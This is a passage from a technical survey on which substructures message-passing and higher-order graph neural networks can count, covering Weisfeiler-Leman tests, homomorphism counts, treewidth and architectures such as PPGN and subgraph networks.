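Message passing also cannot count most patterns made of several stars. Take a three-leaf star plus a separate edge, and two graphs that each have six nodes of degree 3. The first graph has two sides of three nodes, and every node is joined to all three nodes on the opposite side. The second is two triangles with an edge from each corner to its counterpart. A three-leaf star in the first graph uses one node from one side and all three from the other, so the two leftover nodes are on the same side and are not neighbours. In the second graph, the two leftover nodes are always neighbours. The pattern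 therefore occurs zero times in the first graph and six times in the second.

Detecting whether a pattern occurs is slightly easier than counting it. Arvind and colleagues found exactly three patterns, again ignoring isolated nodes, that 1-WL can detect but not count: a three-node path with one separate edge, a three-node path with two separate edges, and two separate three-node paths. The hexagon and the two triangles both contain the first of these patterns, but the hexagon has 12 copies and the two triangles have 18.

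### Why induced counts fail from three nodes up

The limit is stricter for induced counts. Chen and colleagues proved that no message-passing network can induced-count any connected pattern of three or more nodes, with or without features. Their proof uses the pattern to build two graphs that the network cannot distinguish, even though their induced counts of the pattern differ. One example of such a pattern is the tailed triangle, with corners $a$, $b$ and $c$ and a tail $d$ attached to $a$.

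1. Make two copies of the pattern, with nodes $a,b,c,d$ and $a',b',c',d'$.
2. Pick two nodes of the pattern that are not neighbours, here $b$ and $d$.
3. For the first graph, add the missing edge inside each copy, from $b$ to $d$ and from $b'$ to $d'$.
4. For the second graph, start again from the two copies and add the edges across, from $b$ to $d'$ and from $b'$ to $d$.

| Node | Neighbours in the first graph | Neighbours in the second graph |
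|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $b,c,d$ | $b,c,d$ |
| $b$ | $a,c,d$ | $a,c,d'$ |
| $c$ | $a,b$ | $a,b$ |
| $d$ | $a,b$ | $a,b'$ |

The rows for the other four nodes are the same with the primes exchanged. Apart from the primes, the two columns are identical. The four nodes that share a letter start with the same colour. They still share a colour after each round of 1-WL, because their neighbours have the same letters. Therefore, neither 1-WL nor any message-passing network can separate the graphs. Features don't change this, since both copies carry the same ones and the added edges can all carry the same feature.

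The first graph has no induced tailed triangle. It consists of two disconnected four-node pieces, so a copy of this connected four-node pattern would have to fill a whole piece, but each piece has five edges and the pattern has four. The second graph has four copies. Two are the original copies, which are still intact. In the other two, $d'$ is the tail of the triangle $abc$ and $d$ is the tail of $a'b'c'$. A message-passing network has to return the same answer for both graphs, despite their different counts.

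The same construction works for any connected pattern with a missing edge, and the second graph always has at least two induced copies of the pattern. Cliques have no missing edge, so for them the construction compares two intact cliques with the graph made by deleting one edge from each and reconnecting the endpoints with two edges between the cliques. For triangles, this again gives two triangles and a hexagon.

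The argument works only for connected patterns, because a disconnected one could have parts in both pieces of the first graph. Lanzinger and Barceló later removed that condition. In induced counting, 1-WL can count only patterns of one or two nodes, and for featureless graphs those counts follow from the numbers of nodes and edges.

### Why the two theorems do not conflict

A three-node path, which is also a two-leaf star, is on Arvind and colleagues' list of countable patterns, but by Chen and colleagues' theorem, message passing cannot count it. Both results can hold because they concern different counts, as the pair of graphs just built shows.

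Each graph has four nodes of degree 3 and four of degree 2, so the star formula gives $4\cdot3+4\cdot1=16$ three-node paths in both. The first graph contains four triangles and the second contains two. Subtracting three paths for each triangle leaves 4 induced paths in the first graph and 10 in the second.

Message passing can thus compute the total number of three-node paths but not how many of them lie in triangles. It can't count induced three-node paths either, because the difference between that count and the total determines the number of triangles.

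Node features make more patterns countable as subgraphs. Message passing cannot count four-node paths in a featureless graph, but if atoms are labelled by element, it can count chains of nitrogen, carbon, oxygen and hydrogen in that order. In the first layer, each carbon counts its nitrogen neighbours and each oxygen counts its hydrogen neighbours. In the second, each carbon adds up its oxygen neighbours' hydrogen counts and multiplies the sum by its own nitrogen count. The readout sums these products over all carbons. The count is exact because the four elements differ, so no chain can use the same atom twice. But in a chain of four carbons, the fourth atom might be the first one again, as happens in a ring of three.

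Lanzinger and Barceló's classification covers labelled patterns of this kind. A benchmark failure on featureless graphs therefore does not necessarily carry over to molecules. Features do not help with induced counts, however, because the two-copy construction works for any labelling.

### How depth limits the higher tests

The results so far allow any number of layers, but practical networks usually have few. Chen and colleagues therefore also studied k-WL with a fixed number of rounds, and proved that $T$ rounds cannot induced-count a path of $(k+1)2^T$ or more nodes.

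The confusing pair consists of two separate rings of $m$ nodes and one ring of $2m$ nodes, where $m\geq(k+1)2^T$. The large ring has $2m$ induced paths of $m$ nodes. The small rings have none, because any $m$ connected nodes in them form a whole ring. Both graphs can be built from two strands of $m$ nodes. In the small rings, each strand's end connects to its own start, while in the large ring it connects to the other strand's start.

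A tuple of $k$ nodes cannot reveal this difference immediately. Dividing the positions along the strands into $k+1$ blocks of at least $2^T$ positions each leaves at least one block empty on both strands, because the $k$ nodes occupy at most $k$ blocks. Switching strands for every node beyond this gap gives a matching tuple in the other graph. The switch preserves all edges among the tuple's nodes because it breaks edges only inside the gap. In each round, the test replaces one entry of the tuple with another node. The new node may land in the gap, but an empty part at least half as long remains. After $T$ rounds, there is still a gap of at least one position, and the matched tuples still have the same colour.

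For a network that imitates 3-WL, the bound is 16 nodes with two layers, $4\cdot2^3=32$ with three, and 128 with five. The bound adds nothing for 2-WL, because the theorem on connected patterns already rules out counting induced paths of three or more nodes at any depth.

k-WL can count every pattern of up to $k$ nodes, induced or not, before its first round, because a tuple's initial colour records all the edges among its nodes. Chen and colleagues' theorems show that three rounds of 3-WL can count induced paths of up to three nodes and cannot count those of 32 or more, but they leave the large gap from 4 to 31 nodes undecided.

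Lanzinger and Barceló closed this gap by proving that, converted from their folklore numbering, k-WL can induced-count a pattern if and only if the pattern has at most $k$ nodes, however many rounds it runs. For example, 3-WL cannot count induced four-node paths, even with extra rounds. The depth bound still holds for separating particular graphs. Three rounds of 3-WL cannot separate two 32-node rings from one 64-node ring, but enough rounds can, because Arvind and colleagues proved that any two graphs 3-WL confuses have shortest cycles of equal length.

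## Which cycles, paths and cliques the higher tests can count

For induced counts, only the size of the pattern determines whether a test can count it, but for subgraph counts the pattern's structure matters too. 3-WL can count seven-node cycles as subgraphs but not four-node cliques. The difference is explained by homomorphism counts, which allow several nodes of the pattern to map to the same node of the graph.

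### Homomorphism counts

A homomorphism from a pattern $F$ to a graph $G$ maps each node of $F$ to a node of $G$ so that neighbours map to neighbours. Two nodes of $F$ that are not neighbours may map to the same node of $G$, but neighbours cannot, because no node of $G$ is its own neighbour. The number of homomorphisms from $F$ to $G$ is $\mathrm{hom}(F,G)$.

An edge has $2m$ homomorphisms into a graph with $m$ edges, since it can map to each edge in two directions. For a two-edge path, the middle node can map to any node $v$ and each end to any neighbour of $v$, which gives $\sum_v(\deg v)^2$ homomorphisms. A triangle's nodes are all adjacent, so they must map to three different nodes, and the homomorphism count is 6 times the number of triangles in the graph.

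A homomorphism from a four-cycle is a closed walk of four steps, from $w_0$ to $w_1$, $w_2$, $w_3$ and back to $w_0$. Only opposite corners can coincide, which leaves these cases:

- If all four nodes differ, the walk traces a four-cycle. Each four-cycle gives 8 walks, because there are four starting points and two directions.
- If one pair of opposite corners coincides, the walk covers a two-edge path, with the shared node in the middle. Each such path gives 4 walks: the middle can be $w_0=w_2$ or $w_1=w_3$, and the ends can come in either order.
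- If both pairs coincide, the walk goes back and forth along one edge. Each edge gives 2 walks.

Therefore

$$\mathrm{hom}(\text{4-cycle},G)=8\,C_S(G,\text{4-cycle})+4\,C_S(G,\text{2-edge path})+2m.$$

If $G$ is itself a four-cycle, this gives $8+16+8=32$ closed walks. The number of two-edge paths also follows from homomorphism counts, because $\mathrm{hom}(\text{2-edge path},G)=2\,C_S(G,\text{2-edge path})+2m$. Substituting this and solving for the number of four-cycles gives

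$$C_S(G,\text{4-cycle})=\tfrac18\mathrm{hom}(\text{4-cycle},G)-\tfrac14\mathrm{hom}(\text{2-edge path},G)+\tfrac18\mathrm{hom}(\text{edge},G).$$

The five-cycle works the same way. Jin, Bronstein and colleagues (2024), in *Homomorphism Counts for Graph Neural Networks*, give the formula

$$C_S(G,\text{5-cycle})=\tfrac1{10}\mathrm{hom}(\text{5-cycle},G)-\tfrac12\mathrm{hom}(\text{tailed triangle},G)+\tfrac12\mathrm{hom}(\text{triangle},G).$$

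The homomorphic images of a pattern are the pattern itself and every pattern produced by merging non-adjacent nodes, one pair at a time. Merging two non-adjacent nodes of a five-cycle produces the tailed triangle, and merging two non-adjacent nodes of the tailed triangle produces the triangle.

### Treewidth

László Lovász proved in 1967 that two graphs are isomorphic if and only if every pattern has the same number of homomorphisms into both. Using fewer patterns gives a weaker comparison. The Weisfeiler-Leman tests correspond to using only patterns of low treewidth.

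The treewidth of a pattern is defined by covering the pattern with overlapping sets of nodes, called bags, and arranging the bags in a tree. Both ends of every edge must lie together in some bag, and the bags containing any given node must form a connected part of the tree. The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width possible.

A tree needs only bags of two nodes, one for each edge, so its treewidth is 1. For a five-cycle $a,b,c,d,e$, the bags $\{a,b,c\}$, $\{a,c,d\}$ and $\{a,d,e\}$ in a row give width 2, and longer cycles need only more bags of three. In a clique of $k$ nodes, some bag must contain every node, so the treewidth is $k-1$.

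Treewidth can also be defined by a game in which cops chase a robber around the nodes of the pattern. The cops move one at a time and can jump to any node. While a cop is moving, the robber can run any distance along the edges, but not through a node where a cop remains. Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas proved in 1993 that $k+1$ cops can catch the robber exactly when the treewidth is at most $k$. Two cops are enough on a tree, but a cycle requires three.

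### The theorem linking the tests to homomorphism counts

Zdeněk Dvořák in 2010 and, independently, Dell, Grohe and Rattan (2018), in *Lovász Meets Weisfeiler and Leman*, proved that k-FWL confuses two graphs $G$ and $H$ if and only if

$$\mathrm{hom}(F,G)=\mathrm{hom}(F,H)\quad\text{for every pattern } F \text{ of treewidth at most } k.$$

For $k=1$, the test is 1-WL and the patterns are trees and collections of separate trees. Each of these patterns has the same number of homomorphisms into the hexagon as into the two triangles. The two-edge path, for example, has 24 into each. The triangle, which has treewidth 2, has none into the hexagon but 12 into the two triangles.

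One half of the theorem gives a method for computing the counts. To count the placements of a tree with its root on node $v$, the method adds up the placements of each branch at the root over the neighbours of $v$, then multiplies the sums. Message passing can do this layer by layer.

Cycles need pairs of nodes. Let $W_\ell(u,v)$ be the number of walks of $\ell$ steps from $u$ to $v$. Splitting a walk at an intermediate node $w$ gives

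$$W_{a+b}(u,v)=\sum_{w\in V}W_a(u,w)\,W_b(w,v).$$

2-FWL recolours $(u,v)$ using the colours of $(u,w)$ and $(w,v)$, paired for each $w$, as this sum requires. The initial colours determine $W_1$, one round determines $W_2$, and two rounds determine $W_4$. Adding up $W_\ell(u,u)$ over all $u$ gives the number of closed walks of length $\ell$, which equals the number of homomorphisms from a cycle of length $\ell$, so 2-FWL can count these for cycles of any length. The calculation holds two nodes fixed and varies a third, which matches the three nodes in each bag of a cycle. In general, k-FWL holds $k$ nodes fixed and varies one more, which matches patterns with bags of $k+1$ nodes.

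The smallest separating pattern can be exponentially larger than the graphs themselves. Lichter and Vinall-Smeeth (2026), in *An Almost-tight Size Lower Bound for Bounded Treewidth Homomorphism-Distinguishability*, proved that for every $k\geq3$ there are graphs with on the order of $n$ nodes that k-FWL separates, but for which every separating pattern of treewidth at most $k$ has $2^{\Omega(n^{k/2})}$ nodes. Two graphs can therefore have the same homomorphism counts for every such pattern of practical size and still get different colours from k-FWL.

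### The rule for subgraph counts

As with four-cycles and five-cycles, the subgraph count of any pattern is a weighted sum of the homomorphism counts of all its homomorphic images, and none of the weights is zero. If every image has treewidth at most $k$, k-FWL determines every term and therefore the count. Arvind and colleagues observed this in 2018 but could not prove the converse, which Neuen (2023) proved in *Homomorphism-Distinguishing Closedness for Graphs of Bounded Tree-Width*. Together, these results show that k-FWL can subgraph-count a pattern if and only if no homomorphic image of the pattern has treewidth above $k$.

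1-WL cannot count four-node paths, even though the path has treewidth 1, because merging the path's two ends gives a triangle as an image. The hexagon and the two triangles each have 48 walks of three steps. In both graphs, 36 of these retrace an edge they have just taken. The other 12 trace the hexagon's six four-node paths in both directions, whereas in the second graph they go round the two triangles. 1-WL determines the total of 48 but cannot distinguish the walks that trace paths from those that go round triangles.

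The converse is not obvious, because the terms might cancel. Two graphs that k-FWL confuses could differ on several images in ways that leave the weighted sum unchanged. A lemma of Tim Seppelt rules this out as a general explanation, and its proof works by multiplying graphs. The product $G\times K$ has a node for every pair of a node of $G$ and a node of $K$, and two pairs are neighbours if they are neighbours in both parts. Homomorphism counts multiply:

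$$\mathrm{hom}(F,G\times K)=\mathrm{hom}(F,G)\,\mathrm{hom}(F,K).$$

By the theorem above, if k-FWL confuses $G$ and $H$, it also confuses $G\times K$ and $H\times K$. Suppose the subgraph count agreed on all confused pairs. Then for every choice of $K$,

$$\sum_{F'}\alpha_{F'}\,\mathrm{hom}(F',K)\,\big(\mathrm{hom}(F',G)-\mathrm{hom}(F',H)\big)=0,$$

where $F'$ runs over the images and $\alpha_{F'}$ is the weight of each. The functions $\mathrm{hom}(F',\cdot)$ of different images are linearly independent, so the sum can vanish for every $K$ only if each difference is zero. In other words, k-FWL can determine the subgraph count only if it determines the homomorphism count of every single image.

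It remains to show that k-FWL fails on any image of treewidth above $k$. Neuen uses that image as the base graph of the Cai-Fürer-Immerman construction. In the pebble game, Player II moves the twist the way the robber moves in a cops-and-robber game, with the $k+1$ pebbles as the cops. Because the treewidth is above $k$, $k+1$ cops cannot catch the robber. The pebbles therefore cannot trap the twist, and k-FWL cannot distinguish the twisted graph from the untwisted one. But the image has more homomorphisms into the untwisted graph than into the twisted one.

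Lanzinger and Barceló extended the rule to labelled patterns and to every quantity that is a finite weighted sum of homomorphism counts. This includes induced counts, whose sums run over all the patterns formed by adding edges to the original. Adding every missing edge to a pattern with $p$ nodes gives a clique, which has treewidth $p-1$, so whether a test can count induced copies of a pattern depends only on the pattern's number of nodes.

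They also showed that if a test can determine such a quantity, some fixed function assigns a number to each final colour so that adding these numbers over all $k$-tuples gives the exact count. A network that imitates the test could therefore use a summing readout. For any fixed $k$, they give a polynomial-time algorithm for checking the rule for a particular pattern, even though the number of images can grow exponentially with the pattern's size.

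### Why 3-WL stops at seven

3-WL has the same power as 2-FWL, so it can count a pattern if all of the pattern's images have treewidth at most 2. Arvind and colleagues found a simpler way to check this. If the pattern's nodes can be sorted into four groups with an edge between every two groups, some image has treewidth above 2. Otherwise, 3-WL can count the pattern.

For a cycle, going round the nodes and noting their groups gives a closed walk on a four-clique, which must use all six of the clique's edges. Every node of the clique has degree 3, but a closed walk enters and leaves each node equally often, so it uses an even number of edge-ends there. At each of the four nodes, the walk must therefore repeat an edge. One repeated edge serves only two nodes, so the walk needs two repeats and at least eight steps. No cycle of seven or fewer nodes is long enough, but the eight-cycle can follow

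$$a\to b\to c\to b\to d\to c\to a\to d\to a.$$

A path is slightly less constrained, because a walk can use an odd number of edge-ends at the nodes where it starts and finishes. It needs to repeat only one edge, so it has seven steps and eight nodes, like the walk above without its last step. 3-WL can therefore count paths of up to seven nodes. It also can't count longer paths and cycles, since their extra nodes can go in the same group as a neighbour.

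The limit for cycles is higher if the graphs have no short cycles. Arvind and colleagues proved that if 3-WL cannot distinguish two graphs whose shortest cycles have length $g$, the graphs have the same number of cycles of every length up to $2g+1$. This limit is 7 for graphs with triangles and 13 for molecules whose smallest rings have six atoms.

The same reasoning applies to 4-WL, which has the power of 3-FWL. A graph of treewidth 4 needs at least ten edges, and the five-clique has exactly ten. All its nodes have degree 4, so a closed walk can use every edge once. The ten-cycle and the eleven-node path can therefore both fold onto it. Cycles of up to nine nodes and paths of up to ten have too few edges to fold onto any graph of treewidth 4, so 4-WL can count them.

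### Four-cliques in two strongly regular graphs

All nodes of a clique are neighbours, so none can be merged and the clique's only homomorphic image is itself. Counting a clique of $k$ nodes therefore requires $(k-1)$-FWL, or equivalently $k$-WL. The four-clique is the smallest pattern that 3-WL cannot count as a subgraph.

The rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph, the strongly regular pair on 16 nodes mentioned earlier, are an example of this failure. The nodes of both graphs can be drawn as the squares of a four-by-four board. In the rook's graph, edges join squares in the same row or column, as a rook moves. In the Shrikhande graph, the board wraps around so that opposite sides meet, and each square is joined to the squares directly left, right, above and below it, and to the two squares next to it along one of the diagonal directions, the same one for every square. The two graphs are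 the smallest non-isomorphic pair of strongly regular graphs with the same parameters, and 3-WL cannot distinguish any such pair.

The rook's graph has 8 four-cliques, which are its four rows and four columns. The Shrikhande graph has none, because a four-clique needs a triangle among the neighbours of each of its nodes, and the six neighbours of any node in the Shrikhande graph form a hexagon. In the rook's graph they form two separate triangles.

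| Pattern | Rook's graph | Shrikhande graph |
|---|---|---|
| Triangles | 32 | 32 |
| Four-cycles, as subgraphs | 60 | 60 |
| Four-cycles, induced | 36 | 12 |
| Four-cliques | 8 | 0 |
| Sets of six separate edges | 96,000 | 95,872 |
| Eight-node paths | 275,616 | 274,560 |

Arvind and colleagues report the figures in the last two rows. Each pattern can fold onto only one graph of treewidth above 2, the four-clique, so the eight four-cliques account for the whole difference. Each clique adds 16 sets of six edges and 132 eight-node paths.

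The Cai-Fürer-Immerman construction produces the same two graphs. Neuen uses a version that keeps only the inner nodes of each gadget and joins two of them if their selections agree on the edge between the gadgets. With a four-clique as the base, there are four gadgets with four inner nodes each, for a total of 16 nodes. A four-clique in the result consists of one inner node from each gadget, with all four selections in agreement. The untwisted graph has 8 four-cliques, one for each set of base edges that has an even number at every base node: the empty set, the four triangles and the three four-cycles. The twisted graph has none, because the twist prevents all four selections from agreeing.

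### Countable patterns

The table gives the largest pattern of each kind that each test can count on graphs without features.

| Pattern | Type of count | 1-WL | 3-WL | 4-WL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | subgraph | any number of leaves | any number of leaves | any number of leaves |
| Stars | induced | 1 leaf | 2 leaves | 3 leaves |
| Separate edges | subgraph | 2 edges | 5 edges | 9 edges |
| Separate edges | induced | 1 edge | 1 edge | 2 edges |
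| Paths | subgraph | 3 nodes | 7 nodes | 10 nodes |
| Paths | induced | 2 nodes | 3 nodes | 4 nodes |
| Cycles | subgraph | none | 7 nodes | 9 nodes |
| Cycles | induced | none | 3 nodes | 4 nodes |
| Cliques | either | 2 nodes | 3 nodes | 4 nodes |

Stars are easy to count because merging a star's leaves only produces a smaller star. For the other patterns, the subgraph-counting limits rise with the strength of the test, but 3-WL is less capable on patterns in general than these named families suggest. *Beyond Weisfeiler-Lehman* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2024) reports that 3-WL can subgraph-count only 24 of the 112 connected patterns with six nodes.

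### Ranking architectures by the patterns they count

Many practical networks are stronger than 1-WL and weaker than 3-WL, so the tests alone cannot rank them. Zhang and colleagues instead describe an architecture by its homomorphism expressivity, the set of patterns whose homomorphism counts can be determined from its output. The architecture can distinguish two graphs exactly when their counts differ for at least one pattern in the set. For every pattern outside the set, there are two graphs with different counts that the architecture cannot distinguish. One architecture is strictly stronger than another if its set contains all of the other's patterns and at least one more.

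They compared five designs, from weakest to strongest:

| Architecture | Patterns it can homomorphism-count | Six-node patterns: homomorphism counts | Six-node patterns: subgraph counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message passing | trees and collections of trees | 6 | 1 |
| Subgraph network with one marked node | those that lose all cycles when one node is deleted | 51 | 24 |
| Local 2-GNN | some patterns of treewidth at most 2 | 55 | 24 |
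| Local 2-FGNN | slightly more of them | 56 | 24 |
| 2-FGNN, equal to 3-WL | all patterns of treewidth at most 2 | 56 | 24 |

The numbers are out of 112 connected patterns. The two local designs store a vector for each pair of nodes, but update the pair $(u,v)$ using only neighbours of $u$ and $v$ rather than all nodes. Zhang and colleagues describe the patterns these designs can count by starting from a path and attaching further paths, called ears. An ear attached at both ends spans a stretch of an earlier path. In patterns of treewidth at most 2, one can choose the ears so that any two stretches on the same path are either nested or disjoint. Local 2-GNN can count a pattern only if one can choose them so that the stretches on each path each lie inside the next. Local 2-FGNN allows exceptions for stretches of a single edge.

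The four stronger architectures can count exactly the same six-node patterns as subgraphs, even though some can separate more graphs than others. A benchmark that tests only these counts therefore gives no theoretical reason to prefer one of the four over another.

The networks differ when they must count the copies that contain a particular node. The subgraph network can then count cycles of only up to four nodes, while the other three still reach seven. The tailed triangle from the five-cycle formula explains why. For a total count, the network can mark a corner of the triangle, and deleting that corner leaves no cycle. For the count at a particular node, it must mark that node. If folding the five-cycle puts that node at the end of the tail, deleting it leaves the triangle intact. Of the 407 six-node patterns with one node singled out, the subgraph network can subgraph-count 27 and the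 other three can subgraph-count 84.

Local 2-GNN thus matches 3-WL on every cycle and path, and on all these small patterns, with much less computation per layer on sparse graphs. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, described in the section on counting tasks, the errors of trained networks are broadly consistent with the theory.

### Extensions since 2025

*Homomorphism Expressivity of Spectral Invariant Graph Neural Networks* (Gai, Du and colleagues, 2025) identifies the patterns that networks using the eigenvalues and eigenspaces of the adjacency matrix can homomorphism-count. These are the "parallel trees", made by replacing each edge of a tree with one or more paths between the same two ends. They all have treewidth at most 2 but don't include every such pattern, so these networks lie strictly between 1-WL and 3-WL. The networks can still subgraph-count cycles of up to seven nodes,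 and a single layer is enough for cycles of up to six.

Other designs do not fit between two neighbouring tests. *On The Expressive Power of GNN Derivatives* (2025) studies networks that use higher-order derivatives of a message-passing network. With derivatives of order $k$, these networks can count homomorphisms from any pattern that can be made acyclic by deleting $k$ nodes, and they separate some graphs that k-FWL cannot distinguish.

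Another option is to supply the counts as input features. Jin and colleagues show that the separate homomorphism counts in a formula, such as the three terms for the five-cycle, are at least as informative to a network as the subgraph count itself, and usually more so. Any finite list of counts still has limits. *Expressive Power of Deep Homomorphism Networks over Relational Databases* (2026) proves that networks which recount homomorphisms in every layer, using the previous layer's vectors, are strictly stronger than message-passing networks with homomorphism counts added as features.

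The correspondence also extends beyond ordinary graphs. *The WidthWall* (2026) ranks neural networks for hypergraphs, where one edge can join more than two nodes, and *Homomorphism Indistinguishability Beyond Graphs* (2026) covers more general relational data. Both replace treewidth with versions of hypertree width.

Cliques are hard for all the ordinary tests because their treewidth grows with their size. *A Dense Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm for Deciding Bounded-Cliquewidth Homomorphism Indistinguishability* (Curticapean, Neuen and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a test that colours tuples of node sets instead of tuples of nodes. Its power corresponds to cliquewidth, a measure that stays low for many dense patterns and is at most 2 for every clique. The two-dimensional version can therefore count cliques of all sizes, including the four-cliques that distinguish the rook's graph from the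 Shrikhande graph. But a graph of $n$ nodes has $2^n$ node sets, and the running time of the $k$-dimensional version is $4^{kn}$ times a polynomial factor.

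## How networks stronger than GIN gain their power

Message passing cannot separate the hexagon from the two triangles because all twelve nodes always have the same vector. A stronger network can separate the two graphs by storing vectors for pairs or triples of nodes, running message passing on many altered copies of the graph, or adding information to the nodes before the first layer. These methods require extra memory or time, or make the output depend on how the nodes are numbered.

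### Vectors for sets and tuples of nodes

In *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*, Morris and colleagues proposed the k-GNN, which passes messages between sets of $k$ nodes. Two sets are neighbours if they share all but one node, and the initial features of a set record the edges inside it. The hexagon and the pair of triangles each have 20 sets of three nodes. Two of the sets in the pair of triangles contain three edges, but none in the hexagon do, so a 3-GNN can separate the graphs before it passes any messages.

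Morris and colleagues chose sets over ordered tuples to save memory. A graph of 30 nodes has 4,060 sets of three nodes but 27,000 ordered triples. However, *Weisfeiler and Leman go sparse* (2019) describes the set-based version as provably weaker than k-WL on tuples.

A k-GNN can also restrict its messages to local neighbours, which are sets formed by swapping one node for a node adjacent to it in the graph. This restriction helps when $k=2$. If the hexagon's nodes are numbered 1 to 6 in order, the local neighbours of $\{1,2\}$ are $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,6\}$, and neither is an edge. In a triangle, the local neighbours of an edge are the other two edges, so one layer separates the graphs. 2-WL never separates them. It replaces a node with every other node and doesn't record which replacements are adjacent.

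In *Invariant and Equivariant Graph Networks*, Maron, Ben-Hamu and colleagues (2018) started from symmetry instead and worked out every linear layer that is equivariant, meaning that renumbering the input's nodes renumbers the output in the same way. A linear map from one $n\times n$ table to another has $n^4$ weights, one for each pair of output position $(i,j)$ and input position $(k,l)$. Equivariance makes two weights equal whenever their four indices coincide in the same pattern. There are 15 such patterns, from all equal to all different, so the layer has 15 free weights (plus two constant terms) for graphs of any size. It can, for example, copy the table, transpose it, or write the sum of the off-diagonal entries along the diagonal. A layer that returns a single number has two free weights, one for the sum of the diagonal and one for the sum of everything else.

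An invariant graph network of order $k$ stacks such layers on arrays with up to $k$ indices and applies a nonlinear function between them. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, reports that these networks have the same separating power as k-WL. Order 2 is therefore not enough for the hexagon and the two triangles, but order 3 is. A linear layer can write

$$A_{ij}+A_{jk}+A_{ik}-2$$

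at position $(i,j,k)$. Setting negative values to zero leaves 1 where the three nodes form a triangle and 0 everywhere else. The entries add up to 12 for the two triangles and 0 for the hexagon. The network needs $n^3$ numbers for each feature.

### Multiplying the adjacency matrix by itself

Triangles can be counted with only two indices if the network may multiply matrices. Entry $(i,j)$ of $A^2$ is $\sum_w A_{iw}A_{wj}$, the number of common neighbours of $i$ and $j$. For one triangle,

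$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1\\1&0&1\\1&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&1\\1&2&1\\1&1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the two tables entry by entry, written $A\odot A^2$, keeps the entries of $A^2$ that lie on an edge and removes the rest. What remains at each edge is the number of triangles containing it. Every triangle has three edges and each edge appears in both directions, so

$$\text{number of triangles}=\tfrac16\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}(A^2)_{ij}=\tfrac16\,\mathrm{tr}(A^3),$$

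where the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal. In the hexagon, $A^2$ has a 2 at each diagonal position and a 1 for nodes two steps apart. None of these positions is an edge, so the mask removes everything and the count is 0. For the two triangles the masked sum is 12 and the count is 2.

Message passing also uses powers of $A$, but it applies them to a vector. Two rounds of summing turn a vector of ones into the row sums of $A^2$, which equal 4 at every node of both graphs. Summing a row discards the information about which of its entries lay on an edge. *Breaking the Limits of Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2021) identifies the trace and the entry-by-entry product as the operations that make a network more powerful than 1-WL. It also notes that a network can save memory by storing only $M\odot A^s$, for a sparse mask $M$ and a power $s$, instead of the full table. However, the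 designer doesn't know in advance which power a task needs.

PPGN makes matrix multiplication part of a trainable layer. Maron, Ben-Hamu and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Powerful Graph Networks*, feed it an $n\times n$ table with several channels. One channel holds the adjacency matrix, and the others hold the node features on their diagonals. Each block then does the following:

1. Three small networks, $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$, transform the vector at each position $(i,j)$ separately.
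2. For each channel, the block multiplies the matrix from $m_1$ by the matrix from $m_2$.
3. It places the products next to the output of $m_3$, which preserves the earlier information.

Two blocks can compute $A^3$, and the readout can take its trace.

The same operation gives PPGN the power of 3-WL on all graphs. To recolour the pair $(u,v)$, 2-FWL uses the multiset of paired colours of $(u,w)$ and $(w,v)$ over all nodes $w$. If the colours are vectors, sums of products of powers of their coordinates determine this multiset. Each product has one factor that depends on $(u,w)$ and another on $(w,v)$, so a single matrix multiplication computes each sum for every pair at once.

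The proof needs many such sums. For $a$ input channels, it uses $\binom{n+2a}{2a}$ output channels, which is already 46,376 for $n=30$ and $a=2$. Maron and colleagues' experiments used three blocks with 256 or 400 channels, so the architecture's guarantee doesn't automatically apply to the networks they trained.

PPGN stores $n^2$ vectors and takes on the order of $n^3$ steps per block, while a 3-GNN that uses all neighbours stores $n^3$ vectors and takes on the order of $n^4$ steps. *Extending the Design Space of Graph Neural Networks by Rethinking Folklore Weisfeiler-Lehman* (Feng, Kong and colleagues, 2023) showed that a test can gain power without storing more vectors. Its test still colours pairs, but it inserts $t$ extra nodes at a time where 2-FWL inserts one. Each increase in $t$ makes the test strictly stronger, and $t=n-2$ is enough to separate all graphs of up to $n$ nodes. Memory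 for the colours stays at $n^2$, but there are $n^t$ ways to choose the extra nodes for every pair. The paper's network, N²-GNN, sets $t=2$ and reduces the time by drawing the extra nodes from the neighbourhoods of the pair.

### Message passing on marked or cut-out copies

A subgraph network makes one altered copy of the graph for each node, runs ordinary message passing on every copy, and pools the results. There are several ways to alter a copy, and each separates the hexagon from the two triangles:

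- Deleting a node from the hexagon leaves a path of five nodes. Deleting one from the two triangles leaves a triangle and a separate edge. Colour refinement separates these two graphs in its second round, as shown earlier.
- Cutting out a node together with its neighbours gives a path with two edges in the hexagon and a triangle with three edges in the other graph. Counting edges is enough.
- Marking a node $r$ lets message passing count the triangles at $r$. In the first layer, each neighbour of $r$ receives the mark. In the second, each of them counts its own neighbours that also received it. The sum of these counts over the neighbours of $r$ is twice the number of triangles at $r$.

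Summing the triangles at every node counts each triangle three times, so the readout divides by 3. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Subgraph GNN with Provable Substructure Counting Power*, generalised this decomposition to any connected pattern. They attribute the extra power to distance information, because message passing in a marked copy can compute each node's distance from the mark, which it cannot do when all nodes start out the same.

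If every copy has one marked node, the network again stores a table over pairs, with a vector for each pair of a marked node and an ordinary node. *Understanding and Extending Subgraph GNNs by Rethinking Their Symmetries* (2022) proved that such node-based networks cannot distinguish any graphs that 3-WL cannot. For example, they cannot count four-cliques or distinguish the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph.

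I²-GNN exceeds this limit by giving different marks to a node and one of its neighbours. In both the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph, any two adjacent nodes have two common neighbours, but these are adjacent to each other only in the rook's graph. Given both marks, message passing can find the common neighbours in one layer and count the edges between them in the next.

The second mark also lets a network count cycles through a particular node of up to six nodes, rather than four. With one mark, the obstacle to counting five-cycles was the tailed triangle with the marked node at the end of its tail, because deleting that node leaves a triangle. Deleting its neighbour as well removes this obstacle, since only a single edge is left. Two marks are not enough for seven-cycles, because a seven-cycle can fold into a triangle with a tail of two edges. If the marked node is at the end of this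 tail, deleting it and its only neighbour still leaves the triangle.

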